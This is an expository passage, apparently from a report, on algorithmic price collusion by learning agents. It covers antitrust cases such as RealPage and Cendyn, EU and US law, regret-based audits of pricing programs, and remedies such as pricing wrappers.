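When the item's value is known, five bidders are nearly enough to protect the auctioneer's revenue. When the value is uncertain, revenue can stay below half the average value however many bidders there are, even in a correlated equilibrium (CE). Allowing coarse correlated equilibria (CCEs) as well adds a further revenue loss, which is large with two bidders and shrinks as more join.

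Zhang's worst cases require bids that vary with the item's value, while regret is measured only against bids that stay the same whatever the value. A program that also learned from features related to the value would have to meet a stricter regret test, which could raise the auctioneer's guarantee. Switching to a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the next-highest bid, would not help, because the guarantee there is zero.

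### AI traders in financial markets

Financial trading is a third case in which learning agents may harm people outside their group. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates speculators who have private information about an asset and use reinforcement learning to decide how much to trade. A speculator who buys heavily on good news pushes the price up and reveals the news to everyone else, so speculators as a group do better if they all trade cautiously. The simulated speculators learned to sustain profits above the competitive level without agreeing or communicating.

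The simulated market generalises a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle. In Kyle's original, the dealer who sets the price breaks even, so informed traders' profits come from people who trade for other reasons, such as needing cash. Dou and colleagues find that collusion also makes the market less efficient, which can hurt people who never trade the asset but rely on its price, such as those using it to judge how a company is doing.

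Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, says these speculators use Q-learning in an infinitely repeated game. In their presentation, Dou and colleagues describe each trader as maximising its current profit plus the discounted value of what follows. The speculators are therefore not regret minimisers, because external regret does not account for how a trader's current action affects its later profits.

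The paper's two mechanisms also match the earlier explanations for high prices among Q-learners. Fair Observer, an online magazine, describes one as a price trigger that punishes traders who depart from the collusive pattern, and the other as a learning bias that the algorithms share. The price trigger relies on foresight and the shared bias on error, so neither is evidence that no-regret learners would select a collusive CCE.

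In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) disputes Dou and colleagues' use of the word "collusion". He argues that colluding means having a secret agreement, which they say their traders do not have.

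## Whether antitrust law reaches prices that no one agreed

American antitrust law defines collusion much as Brown does. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and courts take all three words to require an agreement. Two sellers that agree to charge the monopoly price violate Section 1 even if they never manage to raise the price. They generally do not violate it if their programs reach that price independently, although buyers pay as much as they would under a successful agreement.

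### What counts as an agreement

A plaintiff must show a meeting of minds or a conscious commitment to a common scheme, as the Third Circuit explained in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026). The sellers need not have put their agreement into words, so a tacit agreement is illegal. Economists use the similar term "tacit collusion" for behaviour that involves no agreement, which is lawful. Judges call this behaviour conscious parallelism, in which each seller watches its rivals and sets its price with their likely reactions in mind.

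The agreement must also restrain trade unreasonably, which courts decide in one of two ways. Under the per se rule, they condemn an agreement without examining its effects. They reserve this rule for agreements that almost always harm competition, such as those between competitors to fix prices or divide markets. Under the rule of reason, which covers most other agreements, they study the market and weigh the harm to competition against the benefits.

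Sellers rarely leave direct evidence of price-fixing, so plaintiffs usually start from parallel conduct and add what courts call plus factors. The Third Circuit lists three main types: a motive to conspire, conduct against the seller's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as exchanged assurances. The first two prove little when there are only a few sellers, because each may keep its price up only because it expects the others to match a cut. The Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues learned to keep prices up for the same reason. Proof that two programs punish price cuts would therefore tend to show lawful interdependence, even though economists who follow Harrington regard punishment as the distinguishing feature of collusion.

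Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act gives the commission a wider power, because it prohibits unfair methods of competition and does not mention agreement. A federal appeals court narrowed that power in 1984, in a case about makers of petrol additives whose pricing practices had allegedly weakened competition without any agreement. The court required some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent business reason. The commission uses section 5 to support its claim that Amazon used an algorithm to get rivals to raise their prices. An owner who sets out to steer rivals could be liable under this test, but one who installs a learning program to maximise profit has an obvious business reason.

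### Concerted practices and collective dominance

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU's main rule against cartels, covers agreements and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition, but without reaching an agreement. The Court of Justice has long allowed firms to adapt intelligently to what their rivals do, but it prohibits direct or indirect contact between them that reveals one firm's plans or influences another's.

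That contact can be slight. *Eturas* (2016) concerned a Lithuanian booking platform that had messaged travel agencies to announce a cap on their discounts. The court held that national courts could presume that an agency which knew of the message had joined in, unless it had distanced itself, for example by objecting publicly. Two programs that only track each other's market prices exchange no such message, so Article 101 leaves roughly the same gap as section 1.

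Article 102, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, does not require any contact. Several firms can hold such a position together, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), dated 3 September, confirm that they can do so through tacit coordination alone. The Commission looks for four things:

- The firms can easily arrive at a shared view of how the coordination should work.
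- Each can see whether the others are keeping to it.
- Each has reason to expect that departing from it would not pay.
- Neither outside competitors nor customers can upset it.

The Commission thinks algorithms can help with the first two. It writes that software from platforms or other third parties may make coordination possible even between dissimilar firms, and that AI may make rivals' conduct easier to observe. It therefore expects that growing use of algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance. The law firm White & Case notes in *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* that the final text has an expanded chapter on the subject.

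This is less of a threat to pricing programs than it sounds. Dominance itself is lawful. The guidelines deal only with abuses that exclude competitors, and two sellers do not exclude anyone by overcharging buyers. The Commission says its account of dominance also applies to exploitative abuses, including excessive prices, but it does not explain in the guidelines how to judge whether a price is excessive. A case against two learning programs would have to prove both excessive pricing, which is difficult, and a form of dominance against which, by the Commission's own account, authorities have rarely enforced Article 102.

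### Competitors that share a vendor and its data

Most of the American cases concern competitors that buy pricing advice from the same company, rather than algorithms that learn independently. The largest involves RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords across the United States. The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords as defendants in January 2025.

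The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out two separate claims under section 1. One is that landlords agreed to share confidential data, such as signed leases and occupancy, which RealPage then used to advise their competitors. The other is that landlords agreed to align their pricing by using the software as RealPage had designed it. That design included "guardrails", rules that overrode the ordinary model and tended to push rents up. The department also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software, because rivals without a similar pool of data could not compete.

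RealPage settled in November 2025. With limited exceptions, its software may no longer use competing landlords' confidential data when it recommends a rent. The company may train its models on such data only if the data are at least twelve months old and do not come from active leases. It may not make it harder for landlords to reject a recommendation, and any limit on the size of rent changes must be the same for increases and decreases. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

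RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing in its settlement with the Department of Justice, Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). North Carolina's own case was still going on, WSOC-TV reported.

Several landlords have settled too, and one of them, Willow Bridge, accepted terms that cover more than data. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026), filed in July, bars Willow Bridge from agreeing "expressly or tacitly" with other landlords to use a particular pricing product. It also bars the company from using another company's software with a built-in price floor, unless Willow Bridge or the property's owner sets the floor. These terms bind only the companies that accepted them. The government's case against RealPage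 ended in a settlement, so it produced no ruling on whether landlords agree with one another merely by using a program as designed.

Two appeals courts have come closer to that question, in cases about the same hotel software from Cendyn. The Ninth Circuit's case, *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (Bea 2025), concerned hotels in Las Vegas, and the Third Circuit's concerned casino-hotels in Atlantic City.

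| | *Gibson* | *Cornish-Adebiyi* |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Separate licences together raised prices | Hotels fixed prices through Cendyn |
| Rivals' confidential data | No allegation that the software used it | Software allegedly used it for each hotel's prices |
| When the hotels adopted the software | 2004 to about 2014 | 2004 to 2018 |
| Alleged acceptance of recommended prices | 90% | 90% |
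| Result | Dismissal upheld, 15 August 2025 | Dismissal reversed, 29 July 2026 |

The Atlantic City plaintiffs alleged a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, in which Cendyn is the hub and each hotel's contract with it is a spoke. The per se rule applies only if there is also a rim, meaning an agreement among the hotels themselves. The trial court found no rim. The Third Circuit disagreed, mainly because the hotels had allegedly supplied confidential data knowing that their competitors did the same and that all would receive prices calculated from it.

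The court also gave weight to the hotels' business model. A casino-hotel loses gambling revenue as well as rent when a room is empty, so falling occupancy should have led at least some hotels to cut their rates. Instead, according to the complaint, they rented 5 percent fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more for them. The judges wrote that they could think of no explanation other than collusion. They concluded this too quickly, since they had noted a few pages earlier that sellers in concentrated markets may avoid undercutting each other without any agreement. The shared data support the result better.

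The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The Las Vegas plaintiffs had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed among themselves, and Bea remarked that the analysis might change if Cendyn had shared confidential information among them. The Third Circuit decided only that the allegations were plausible enough to proceed, and expressly made no finding about how the software works. Its decision still matters because, as Covington's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026) points out, several district courts had dismissed similar claims and the Ninth Circuit had been the only appeals court to rule on one. The Supreme Court declined to hear *Gibson* in April 2026.

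California is one of two states that have written rules for shared pricing software. Its Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", a method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement in restraint of trade, and separately prohibits coercing anyone to adopt the prices it recommends. It also makes these cases easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

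New York's law applies only to housing but goes further. It treats landlords as having made an unlawful agreement if they set rents on the advice of software that collects and processes data from several owners or managers, even if there was no meeting of minds. A federal court has since blocked part of the law, which raises a constitutional problem for similar legislation, according to PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026).

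### Competitors that choose similar software separately

In *Gibson*, the Ninth Circuit assumed that competitors used the same pricing product without pooling their data or agreeing on what to buy. Judge Bea compared Cendyn, the software's vendor, to a research firm that tells several hotels what their guests want. All the hotels may then charge more, but each still has as much reason as before to win customers from the others. Even if each hotel licensed the software because it knew its rivals had, this would be conscious parallelism.

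The comparison works for advice about demand, but pricing programs also react to one another. Two copies of UCB can get stuck charging high prices, and margins at German petrol stations rose only where both local rivals had adopted pricing software. Sellers who knew of such results might each choose the same software as their rival because they expected weaker competition. Under the reasoning in *Gibson*, that choice would still be lawful as long as each seller made it independently.

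The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* (2025) describes an attempt to overturn the ruling. The institute objected to the requirement that plaintiffs show how the licences themselves restrained competition among the hotels. Bea did not decide whether a seller restrains trade by giving an outside company binding control of its prices, because the Las Vegas hotels could override the software. Many autonomous agents set prices without human approval, so a case about them might raise that question directly.

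Sellers would also lose the protection of *Gibson* if they discussed which program to install, or if they coordinated parts of their software's design and then trained it separately, which Eschenbaum and colleagues found could keep prices high. A court could treat the talks about design as the agreement, even if nobody mentioned a price.

California's definition of a common pricing algorithm may well cover two sellers that separately run the same program on each other's public prices. But the statute prohibits using such an algorithm only when there is also an agreement or coercion, so it changes little for these sellers.

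### Programs that learn high prices on their own

A plaintiff has very little evidence of an agreement when two sellers train their own programs, share no vendor and see only public prices. The plaintiff can show parallel pricing but hardly any plus factors. The most promising plus factor is conduct against a seller's own interest, and whether it is present depends on what the court compares the conduct with.

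Suppose the sellers' prices follow the ten-round script that approximates the most profitable CCE of the simple Bertrand market. No fixed price would have earned either seller more, so by that comparison neither acted against its interest. But either could have earned far more by charging one step less than it did in every round, which makes its restraint look suspicious. Either seller could reply that its rival would soon have cut prices too, and American law allows a seller to keep its price up for that reason.

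The answer is different under Article 102, because it depends on whether the sellers have a reason not to deviate. The scripted programs meet this condition. A seller that charges 0.9 when the script sets 1.0 earns 0.4 extra in that round, but its rival then switches to ordinary learning. Once prices have fallen to the competitive level of 0.1 or 0.2, each seller earns at most 0.1 per round instead of an average of 0.36, so two such rounds are enough to lose more than the deviation gained. The European Commission accepts that the prospect of a return to normal competition can be a sufficient deterrent. The Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues also meet the condition, since their punishments nearly always made undercutting unprofitable.

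Collective dominance covers sellers that keep prices high because they expect retaliation if they cut them. It does not cover a seller committed to a fixed distribution of prices, which never reacts to its rival and so deters nothing. It also does not cover two UCB programs that keep their prices high by mistake, with no prospect of retaliation. The harm to buyers can be just as large in these cases.

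### What should count as the offence

Lawyers debated whether to prohibit tacit collusion long before software set prices. Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a court cannot sensibly order a seller to ignore how its rivals will react, because that would mean ordering it to behave irrationally. Richard Posner had once wanted antitrust law to reach tacit collusion, but as a judge in 2015 he wrote that under a ban, a seller whose most profitable price happened to match its rivals' would not know what it could safely charge. Bea takes the same view in *Gibson*, writing that pricing to maximise profit "is how one competes".

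Software weakens the argument about remedies, because a court can order a firm to run a program that ignores rivals' reactions, even though it cannot order a manager to ignore them. The argument about fair warning is harder to answer. Two owners might each install a no-regret learner, never speak to each other, and later find that the record of play is a high-price CCE. If they chose mean-based learners, the theorems of Bichler and colleagues would have given them reason to expect competitive prices in a market of this kind. They did nothing wrong when they installed the learners and had no reason to foresee the high prices, so the agreement requirement rightly protects them. But it still protects them after years of high profits, when they could easily have found out about the high prices.

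The agreement requirement may also leave a smaller gap in the law than it seems to. The proofs that no-regret learners can sustain high prices rely on matching scripts. A plaintiff who found such scripts in two firms' code would have strong evidence of an agreement, and the per se rule would apply. The requirement protects high prices more when they arise without matching scripts, as they did with the Q-learners and the language-model agents.

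Harrington proposed in 2018 that researchers identify the properties that lead pricing programs to collude, and that the law then prohibit firms from using programs with those properties. Under current law, collusion between people is unlawful because of the communication that brings it about, and independent programs do not communicate in that sense. However, an authority can inspect a program's strategy in a way that it cannot inspect a manager's intentions. It can read the code, or feed the program a series of rival prices and record its responses. Firms could test their software beforehand, so they would have fair warning.

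How well this works depends on which properties go on the list. A ban on punishing price cuts could cover the scripted programs, which switch permanently to competition after a departure. But it could also cover programs that match a rival's discount, which is ordinary competition, and it would not cover the committed seller, whose fixed distribution contains no punishment. High prices also often come from a pair of programs, as with UCB, so a firm's program could be harmless until a competitor happened to install the same one.

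Harrington has also criticised proposals to ban communication channels between algorithms, or to ban pricing algorithms altogether. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) agree in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*. They prove that in some games, learners that compete well cannot avoid generating information that is valuable to each other, and conclude that the California and New York laws are at odds with learning. That conclusion depends on a very broad reading of the statutes, since both target software that uses data from several competitors, and neither prohibits two separately trained programs from reacting to market prices.

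The argument of Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov points towards a third approach, which would judge sellers by what buyers pay. It would cover the two no-regret learners, whatever their code contained, as well as the committed seller and the UCB programs.

Deciding who should be liable for the price is harder. When one seller commits to a distribution of prices and the other learns, both profit, but the learner has only played its best reply to prices it did not choose. An outcome test would hold it liable for its rival's strategy. High margins can also arise under competition, when one seller's costs are well below its rival's. A court would need to know both sellers' costs and how demand responds to price before it could call a price too high, and neither seller knows its rival's costs. The court would then have to set a lawful price, as a price regulator does.

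These difficulties are much greater for damages than for an order to change a program in future. In *Eturas*, the court tied responsibility to what each agency knew and did after receiving the message, and a court might limit liability for pricing programs similarly. An owner whose program had drifted to high prices would face no penalty for the drift, but could face one for leaving the program unchanged after an authority had shown it the evidence. Neither section 1 nor Article 101 currently imposes a duty to change the program at that point. A legislature that created one would have to decide what evidence an authority must show, and whether it should include the seller's regret.

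## Testing for competition from a seller's pricing data

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose judging a seller by its swap regret, which an auditor would estimate from records the pricing program keeps while in use. They define a seller as competing if its average swap regret approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. An auditor can check each seller separately, without the program's code or evidence of an agreement.

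Harrington had suggested reading a program's code or feeding it test prices, and Hartline and colleagues see problems with both. The code of a neural network reveals little about how it will price, and firms have trade secrets to protect. A program can also be designed to price competitively only during tests, much as Volkswagen's engine software reduced emissions during emissions tests. Market records avoid these problems, but they cover only what happened. A seller that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one will pass if the competitive one comes up. Hartline and colleagues accept this in their 2025 refinement of the test, and prove that no auditor could recover a program's regret averaged over such coin tosses from the records alone.

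### Why the test uses swap regret

Blum and Mansour's method guarantees a seller low swap regret whatever its rivals do. It requires only modest computation, so a regulator could reasonably require every seller to keep its swap regret low. Hartline rejects Nash equilibrium as the standard because programs cannot always find one in a reasonable time and because it does not account for what sellers privately know about demand.

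That private knowledge matters in ordinary markets. Hotels in a business district know that demand is higher during the week, so their prices rise and fall together without any collusion. This shared movement does not by itself raise their swap regret, which measures only whether each price was, on average, the best reply to the conditions in which the seller charged it.

In 2026 Hartline and colleagues gave an example of a learner with three actions. The first earns 1/2 per round in the first half of the game and −1 in the second half. The second earns −1 and then 1, and the third always earns 0. No fixed action earns more than 0 overall. But a learner with no swap regret averages at least 1/4, because it has to play the first action in the first half and then the second action in at least half of the remaining rounds. Its choices therefore carry valuable information. For this reason, Hartline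 and colleagues recommend testing sellers' pricing records instead of banning such information, and looking more closely at vendors that several competitors share.

External regret would be an easier standard to meet, but every CCE satisfies it. For example, the sellers who follow the ten-round script in the simple Bertrand market would pass, although their swap regret is 0.26 per round. A mean-based learner and the rival that exploits its long memory also both pass an external-regret test.

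Hartline and colleagues add an example with private information. Two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and a buyer's value for each product is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products below 0.5, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. It earns 0.178 per buyer, more than the 0.177 it could earn with the best single price, so it has no external regret. But it would earn 0.191 if it replaced 0.66 with 0.60. The example is weaker than the script, because seller 2 would have earned more at 0.57 and so would fail even an external-regret test.

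### From records to a verdict

The test has five steps.

1. In each round $t$, the program logs the probability $\pi^t(p)$ that it gave to each price, the price it drew and the quantity it sold.
2. The auditor estimates what the seller would have sold at every price. If the program charged $p$ and sold $x$, the estimate $\hat x^t(p)$ is $x/\pi^t(p)$, and for all other prices it is zero. A price with a probability of 5 percent thus counts twenty times over when it comes up and not at all otherwise, which is correct on average.
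3. For an assumed cost $c$, the estimated profit at price $p$ in round $t$ is $g^t(p)=(p-c)\,\hat x^t(p)$. The average gain from charging $q$ whenever the seller charged $p$ is then

$$\frac1T\sum_t \pi^t(p)\left[g^t(q)-g^t(p)\right].$$

   The largest gain for each $p$, added up over all prices, is the estimated swap regret.

4. The auditor rarely knows the seller's cost, so it chooses the cost within a plausible range that makes the estimated regret lowest. This adapts the method that Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos used to infer what clicks were worth to advertisers.
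5. The auditor adds a margin of error. The seller passes if the total is at most $2r$, where $r$ is the target level of regret.

The margin is wide when a program rarely tries some of its prices, because the records then contain little information about what those prices would have earned. This places the burden of proof on the seller. A seller whose regret is above $2r$ at every plausible cost will very probably fail, no matter how short the record is, while a seller with low regret can be confident of passing only when the record is long enough.

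### How many rounds an auditor needs

Hartline gives the required number of rounds, up to a constant factor, as

$$n\approx\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{a\,r}\right)^2\ln\frac{k}{d}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of allowed prices, $\bar p$ is the highest price, $a$ is the lowest probability the program gives to any price, $r$ is the target regret, and $d$ is the accepted chance of a wrong verdict.

With ten prices up to 1, a minimum probability of 0.05, a target of 0.1 and a 5 percent chance of error, the fraction is 2,000. Multiplying its square, 4 million, by $\ln 200$, about 5.3, shows that the auditor needs about 21 million rounds. The constants in the theorem of Hartline and colleagues raise this to 73 million, but their proof requires four times as many, or 293 million.

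A seller that set a new price every five minutes would take two centuries to complete 21 million rounds. A large online shop that drew a fresh price for each of a million daily visitors would take three weeks, or about ten months with the full constants. Hartline and colleagues say in the 2025 refinement that the method suits online markets with very frequent transactions.

Even this calculation assumes a lot of experimentation. If each of ten prices has a probability of at least 5 percent, the program picks half of its prices at random. Hartline and colleagues show how to add random prices to any robust algorithm, and prove that this raises its regret by at most $ka$, which here is 0.5, five times the target.

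So much experimenting could also make the market less competitive. In the simple Bertrand market, if a rival charges 0.1 half the time and a random price otherwise, a seller earns 0.14 per round by charging 0.5 but only 0.07 by charging 0.1. Lowering the minimum probability to 1 percent removes this incentive, but the auditor needs 25 times as many rounds, about 530 million.

The target of 0.1 is also too lenient for some markets. In the baseline market of Calvano and colleagues, regret at the typical collusive price is only 0.031, so the auditor would need a target of about 0.015. At that target, with fifteen possible prices, the highest about 2, and a minimum probability of 1 percent, the formula gives roughly 230 billion rounds.

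These numbers of rounds are sufficient, but better statistics might reduce them considerably. However, the test's margin of error comes from the same analysis, so in the ten-price case, a program that gave some price only a 5 percent chance in every round could not pass before about 18 million rounds, even if it had no regret.

### Prices that a seller never charges

The 2024 test requires the program to give every price some chance of being chosen in every round. In the refinement, Hartline and colleagues drop this requirement, partly because sellers have harmless reasons to avoid some prices, such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00. When a price had no chance of being chosen, the auditor assumes that the seller would have sold as much at that price as at the next lower price the program might have chosen. If there was no such lower price, the auditor assumes that every buyer would have bought.

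Demand never rises with the price, so these are the highest sales that the records allow. The regret calculated from these sales is the seller's pessimistic regret. Hartline and colleagues prove that no test more lenient than one based on pessimistic regret can reliably fail sellers whose regret does not vanish.

The assumption adds at most a cent per sale to the pessimistic regret of the seller that skips 3.00, but it adds much more for a seller that never varies its price. If both sellers in the simple Bertrand market always charge 0.1, each sells half a unit per round and has no regret. But neither has tried a higher price, so the auditor must assume that each could also have sold half a unit at 1.0. That would have earned 0.5 instead of 0.05, so a perfectly competitive seller would have a pessimistic regret of 0.45 and fail the test.

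The refinement also helps sellers that have not logged their probabilities. If a program changes its probabilities slowly enough, the auditor can estimate them from how often the program charged each price in nearby rounds.

### What an inflated cost can hide

Hartline and colleagues also tested the audit on two Q-learners without memory, in the market with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. After a million rounds the Q-learners usually charged 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. They used their true costs, but prices like these would be competitive for sellers with higher costs. The table shows how the regret of a seller that always charges 0.60 against a rival at 0.65 depends on the cost the auditor assumes.

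| Assumed cost | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best price on the grid | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Regret per round | 0.0061 | 0.0031 | 0.0006 | 0 | 0 | 0.0019 | 0.0044 |

In the simulation, where the programs also experimented, estimated regret was about 0.012 at the true cost and 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, an auditor who knew the cost would flag the seller, but one who accepted any cost up to 0.3 would not.

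This comparison leaves out the margin of error. The programs chose a random price in only 1 percent of rounds. If they spread those rounds evenly over the 19 prices, the margin after a million rounds would be about 150, although profit in this market cannot exceed 1 per round. The programs would fail the full test, but so would any competitive seller that experimented as little. The simulation is better read as showing what an auditor with unlimited data would conclude.

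More data would not solve the cost problem. In the baseline market of Calvano and colleagues, the monopoly price of 1.93 would be the competitive price if both sellers' costs were 1.53 instead of 1. Hartline and colleagues therefore suggest investigating which costs are reasonable in each market, as courts do under the rule of reason. They also suggest that outside vendors' software could log the costs sellers enter. Those logs help only if the entries are true, but Kolumbus and Nisan showed that a seller can gain by giving its own program a false cost.

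### Sellers that the test misjudges

When a committed seller leads a learner to raise its price, Hartline and colleagues think the audit should clear the learner, because the audit catches the committed seller, which is responsible for the increase. But this protects buyers only if the audit covers both sellers. If a regulator tested only pricing software, it would miss a seller that committed to high prices by hand, and it could not detect the harm from the learner's clean result.

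A seller can also fail the test out of ignorance. Hartline acknowledges that a committed leader looks the same as a seller that posts a high price without knowing whether it is a good price. Hartline and colleagues reply that good algorithms are easy to obtain, so a profit-seeking firm has no sound reason to use a bad one. This argument is more convincing for a large online retailer than for a small shop.

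A test based on regret would also penalise mistakes that benefit buyers, which isn't justified. In the baseline market, a seller with a cost of 1 that charges 1.20 against a rival at 1.47 has regret of 0.078, slightly more than the 0.074 of a seller in a perfect cartel. A regulator could avoid this by counting only what a seller could have gained by lowering its price.

Sellers that avoid undercutting rivals because they expect retaliation also fail the test. Hartline and colleagues see a problem with pricing programs that take rivals' reactions into account, because such programs may settle on prices that are not best replies in a single round. The test could therefore catch the Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues, given enough data and a reliable estimate of their costs. American law currently allows sellers to hold back for this reason, so a legislature would have to change the law before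 failing the test could be an offence.

Shifts in demand are less of a problem, since the theory allows demand to change in any way from round to round. Some algorithms keep swap regret low however demand changes, but not every sensible algorithm does. Hartline points out that charging whichever price has earned the most so far is optimal when payoffs keep coming from the same distribution, but can perform badly when they don't. A seller using that rule could fail the test after an unexpected change in demand, without any collusion.

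Changing costs are harder to accommodate, because the test assumes one fixed cost. Suppose costs in the baseline market are 1.0 in half of the rounds and 1.4 in the other half, and both sellers always charge the competitive price for the current cost. No single cost explains both prices. Regret is lowest if the auditor assumes a cost of about 1.2, but it is still 0.011, a third of the regret at the typical collusive price. A petrol station whose wholesale costs rise and fall could therefore look suspicious even if it prices competitively, unless the auditor tests periods with different costs separately.

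### Screens for bid rigging

Economists were looking for collusion in bidding records before anyone proposed auditing pricing programs. In *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022) found oddly few losing bids just above the winning bid in auctions for Japanese public contracts, where the lowest bid wins.

Suppose that in a long series of auctions for contracts, no losing bid came within 2 percent of the winning bid. The winners could then have asked for almost 2 percent more each time and still won. This would have been more profitable whatever their costs, so high costs cannot explain the pattern. Chassang and colleagues show that extreme forms of this pattern are inconsistent with competition, whatever information the bidders had.

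This reasoning resembles a regret test, but the two methods need different data. As Hartline and colleagues explain, Chassang and colleagues use every bidder's bids and the known rules of the auction, and consider only proportional changes to a firm's bids. In return, they can let a firm's costs differ from one auction to the next. Hartline and colleagues need data from only one seller and consider any replacement of one price by another. The difference matters for a collusive CCE such as the ten-round script, where the two sellers always charge the same price, so a screen for missing close bids would not flag them.

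Firms can also learn what a screen tests for. Kawai and Nakabayashi followed firms after an intervention and compared them with a control group. The firms' bids no longer failed a test for bid rigging, but the evidence suggested that they were still colluding and had changed their bids to hide it. Owners of pricing programs could adapt to a published audit in the same way, most easily by making their costs seem higher.

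### Looking for punishment

Another approach is to test for the punishment that keeps prices high. *Collusion in Auctions with Constrained Bids* (Chassang and Ortner, 2019) does this without observing any firm's strategy. A minimum price limits how severely a cartel can punish a member that undercuts, so the cartel may no longer be able to keep bids as high. Introducing one can therefore lower the winning bids, a counterintuitive effect that points to collusion. The paper finds evidence of this effect in Japanese procurement data. However, the method requires a change in the rules, which is rare in most pricing markets.

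An auditor with access to the programs can look for punishment directly. Calvano and colleagues did so by forcing one program to undercut and watching the other's response. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, go further. They record what frozen copies of both programs would charge after every possible pair of prices, and draw an arrow from each pair to the next. If the programs are competing, most pairs should lead straight back to the usual prices, but if they are colluding, many should first lead to a pair of low prices that serves as punishment.

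They trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learners, some of which gave future profits more weight than others did. The profit gain tended to be higher when more of the routes back to the usual prices ran through a single pair of prices, with a correlation of 0.67. Among the most collusive of the learners that gave future profits more weight, typically 223 of the 224 other price pairs led back through the same one. The auditor can calculate this measure without data on costs, demand or competitive prices, so inflated costs cannot distort it.

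The measure misses punishment that never ends. Eschenbaum and Meylahn listed all 101 equilibria of a version with three prices and classed 28 as competitive by their main outcome. In 27 of those 28, sellers could also sustain a high price, because deviating from it would lead to a permanent return to competition. Their Q-learners hardly ever learned such strategies, but the scripted players in Monnot and Piliouras use one. The measure would also miss a seller committed to a fixed distribution of prices.

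Eschenbaum and Meylahn present their method as a way to decide where to investigate further. They have no cut-off that separates collusion from competition, and have not tested the method on programs that randomise or keep learning. The number of questions also grows quickly, from 225 for two sellers with fifteen prices and one round of memory to more than 11 million for three sellers with the same fifteen prices and two rounds of memory. The auditor would also have to verify that the frozen copies match the programs setting prices in the market.

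## Preventing high prices through algorithms, platforms and rules

Buyers may have paid high prices for millions of rounds by the time a regret audit flags a seller. Regulators and online platforms could act sooner by changing how pricing programs learn, which sellers buyers see, or what information the programs receive. No single measure addresses every cause of high prices, and some leave buyers worse off if regulators misjudge the cause.

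### Requiring algorithms that compete

A regulator could require every seller to use an algorithm that provably reaches competitive prices. The safest requirement is no swap regret, because it keeps prices low under both all-or-nothing and logit demand. Domination avoidance is easier to satisfy. Nisan and Zerah point out that even fictitious play satisfies it, where a seller always charges the best price against the mix of prices its rival has charged so far. But domination avoidance does not stop scripted sellers from keeping prices high in an all-or-nothing market.

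With two sellers, both have to use no-swap-regret algorithms to keep prices low, because a seller facing a no-swap-regret learner can profit by committing to random prices that draw the learner's prices upwards. Sellers are therefore unlikely to adopt such algorithms voluntarily. Maiti and colleagues proved that when three or more sellers of the same good have equal costs, two no-swap-regret learners are enough to keep prices low. Prices also stay low if enough sellers meet the weaker standard of no external regret.

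### Pricing wrappers

Chassang and Ortner (2022), in *Regulating Collusion*, propose that sellers keep their existing software but put it inside a "pricing wrapper", a second program that has the last word on the price. In each round the seller's own program recommends a price, and the wrapper either charges it or picks another. For each price it has charged, and separately for each level of the seller's cost, the wrapper estimates two things:

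- how much more the seller would have earned in those rounds at each other price;
- how much more it would have earned in those rounds by following the recommendations.

The wrapper shifts away from a price when either figure is positive. Learning rules like those Hart and Mas-Colell devised can reduce all these averages to zero in the long run. With ten prices and five cost levels, the wrapper has 500 averages to control.

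Suppose two sellers' programs recommend the prices in the ten-round script for the simple market. In the four rounds at 1.0, each seller earns 0.5 per round and would have earned 0.9 by charging 0.9, so its wrapper starts to replace 1.0 with 0.9. Once both wrappers do this, each seller earns 0.45 per round and would have earned 0.8 by charging 0.8, so the price falls again. A wrapper that controlled only external regret would not change the scripted prices.

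A program that has useful information about demand still influences prices. If its recommendations earn more than any pricing rule based on cost alone, the wrapper eventually follows them most of the time. A hotel's program could therefore still charge more on busy weekdays.

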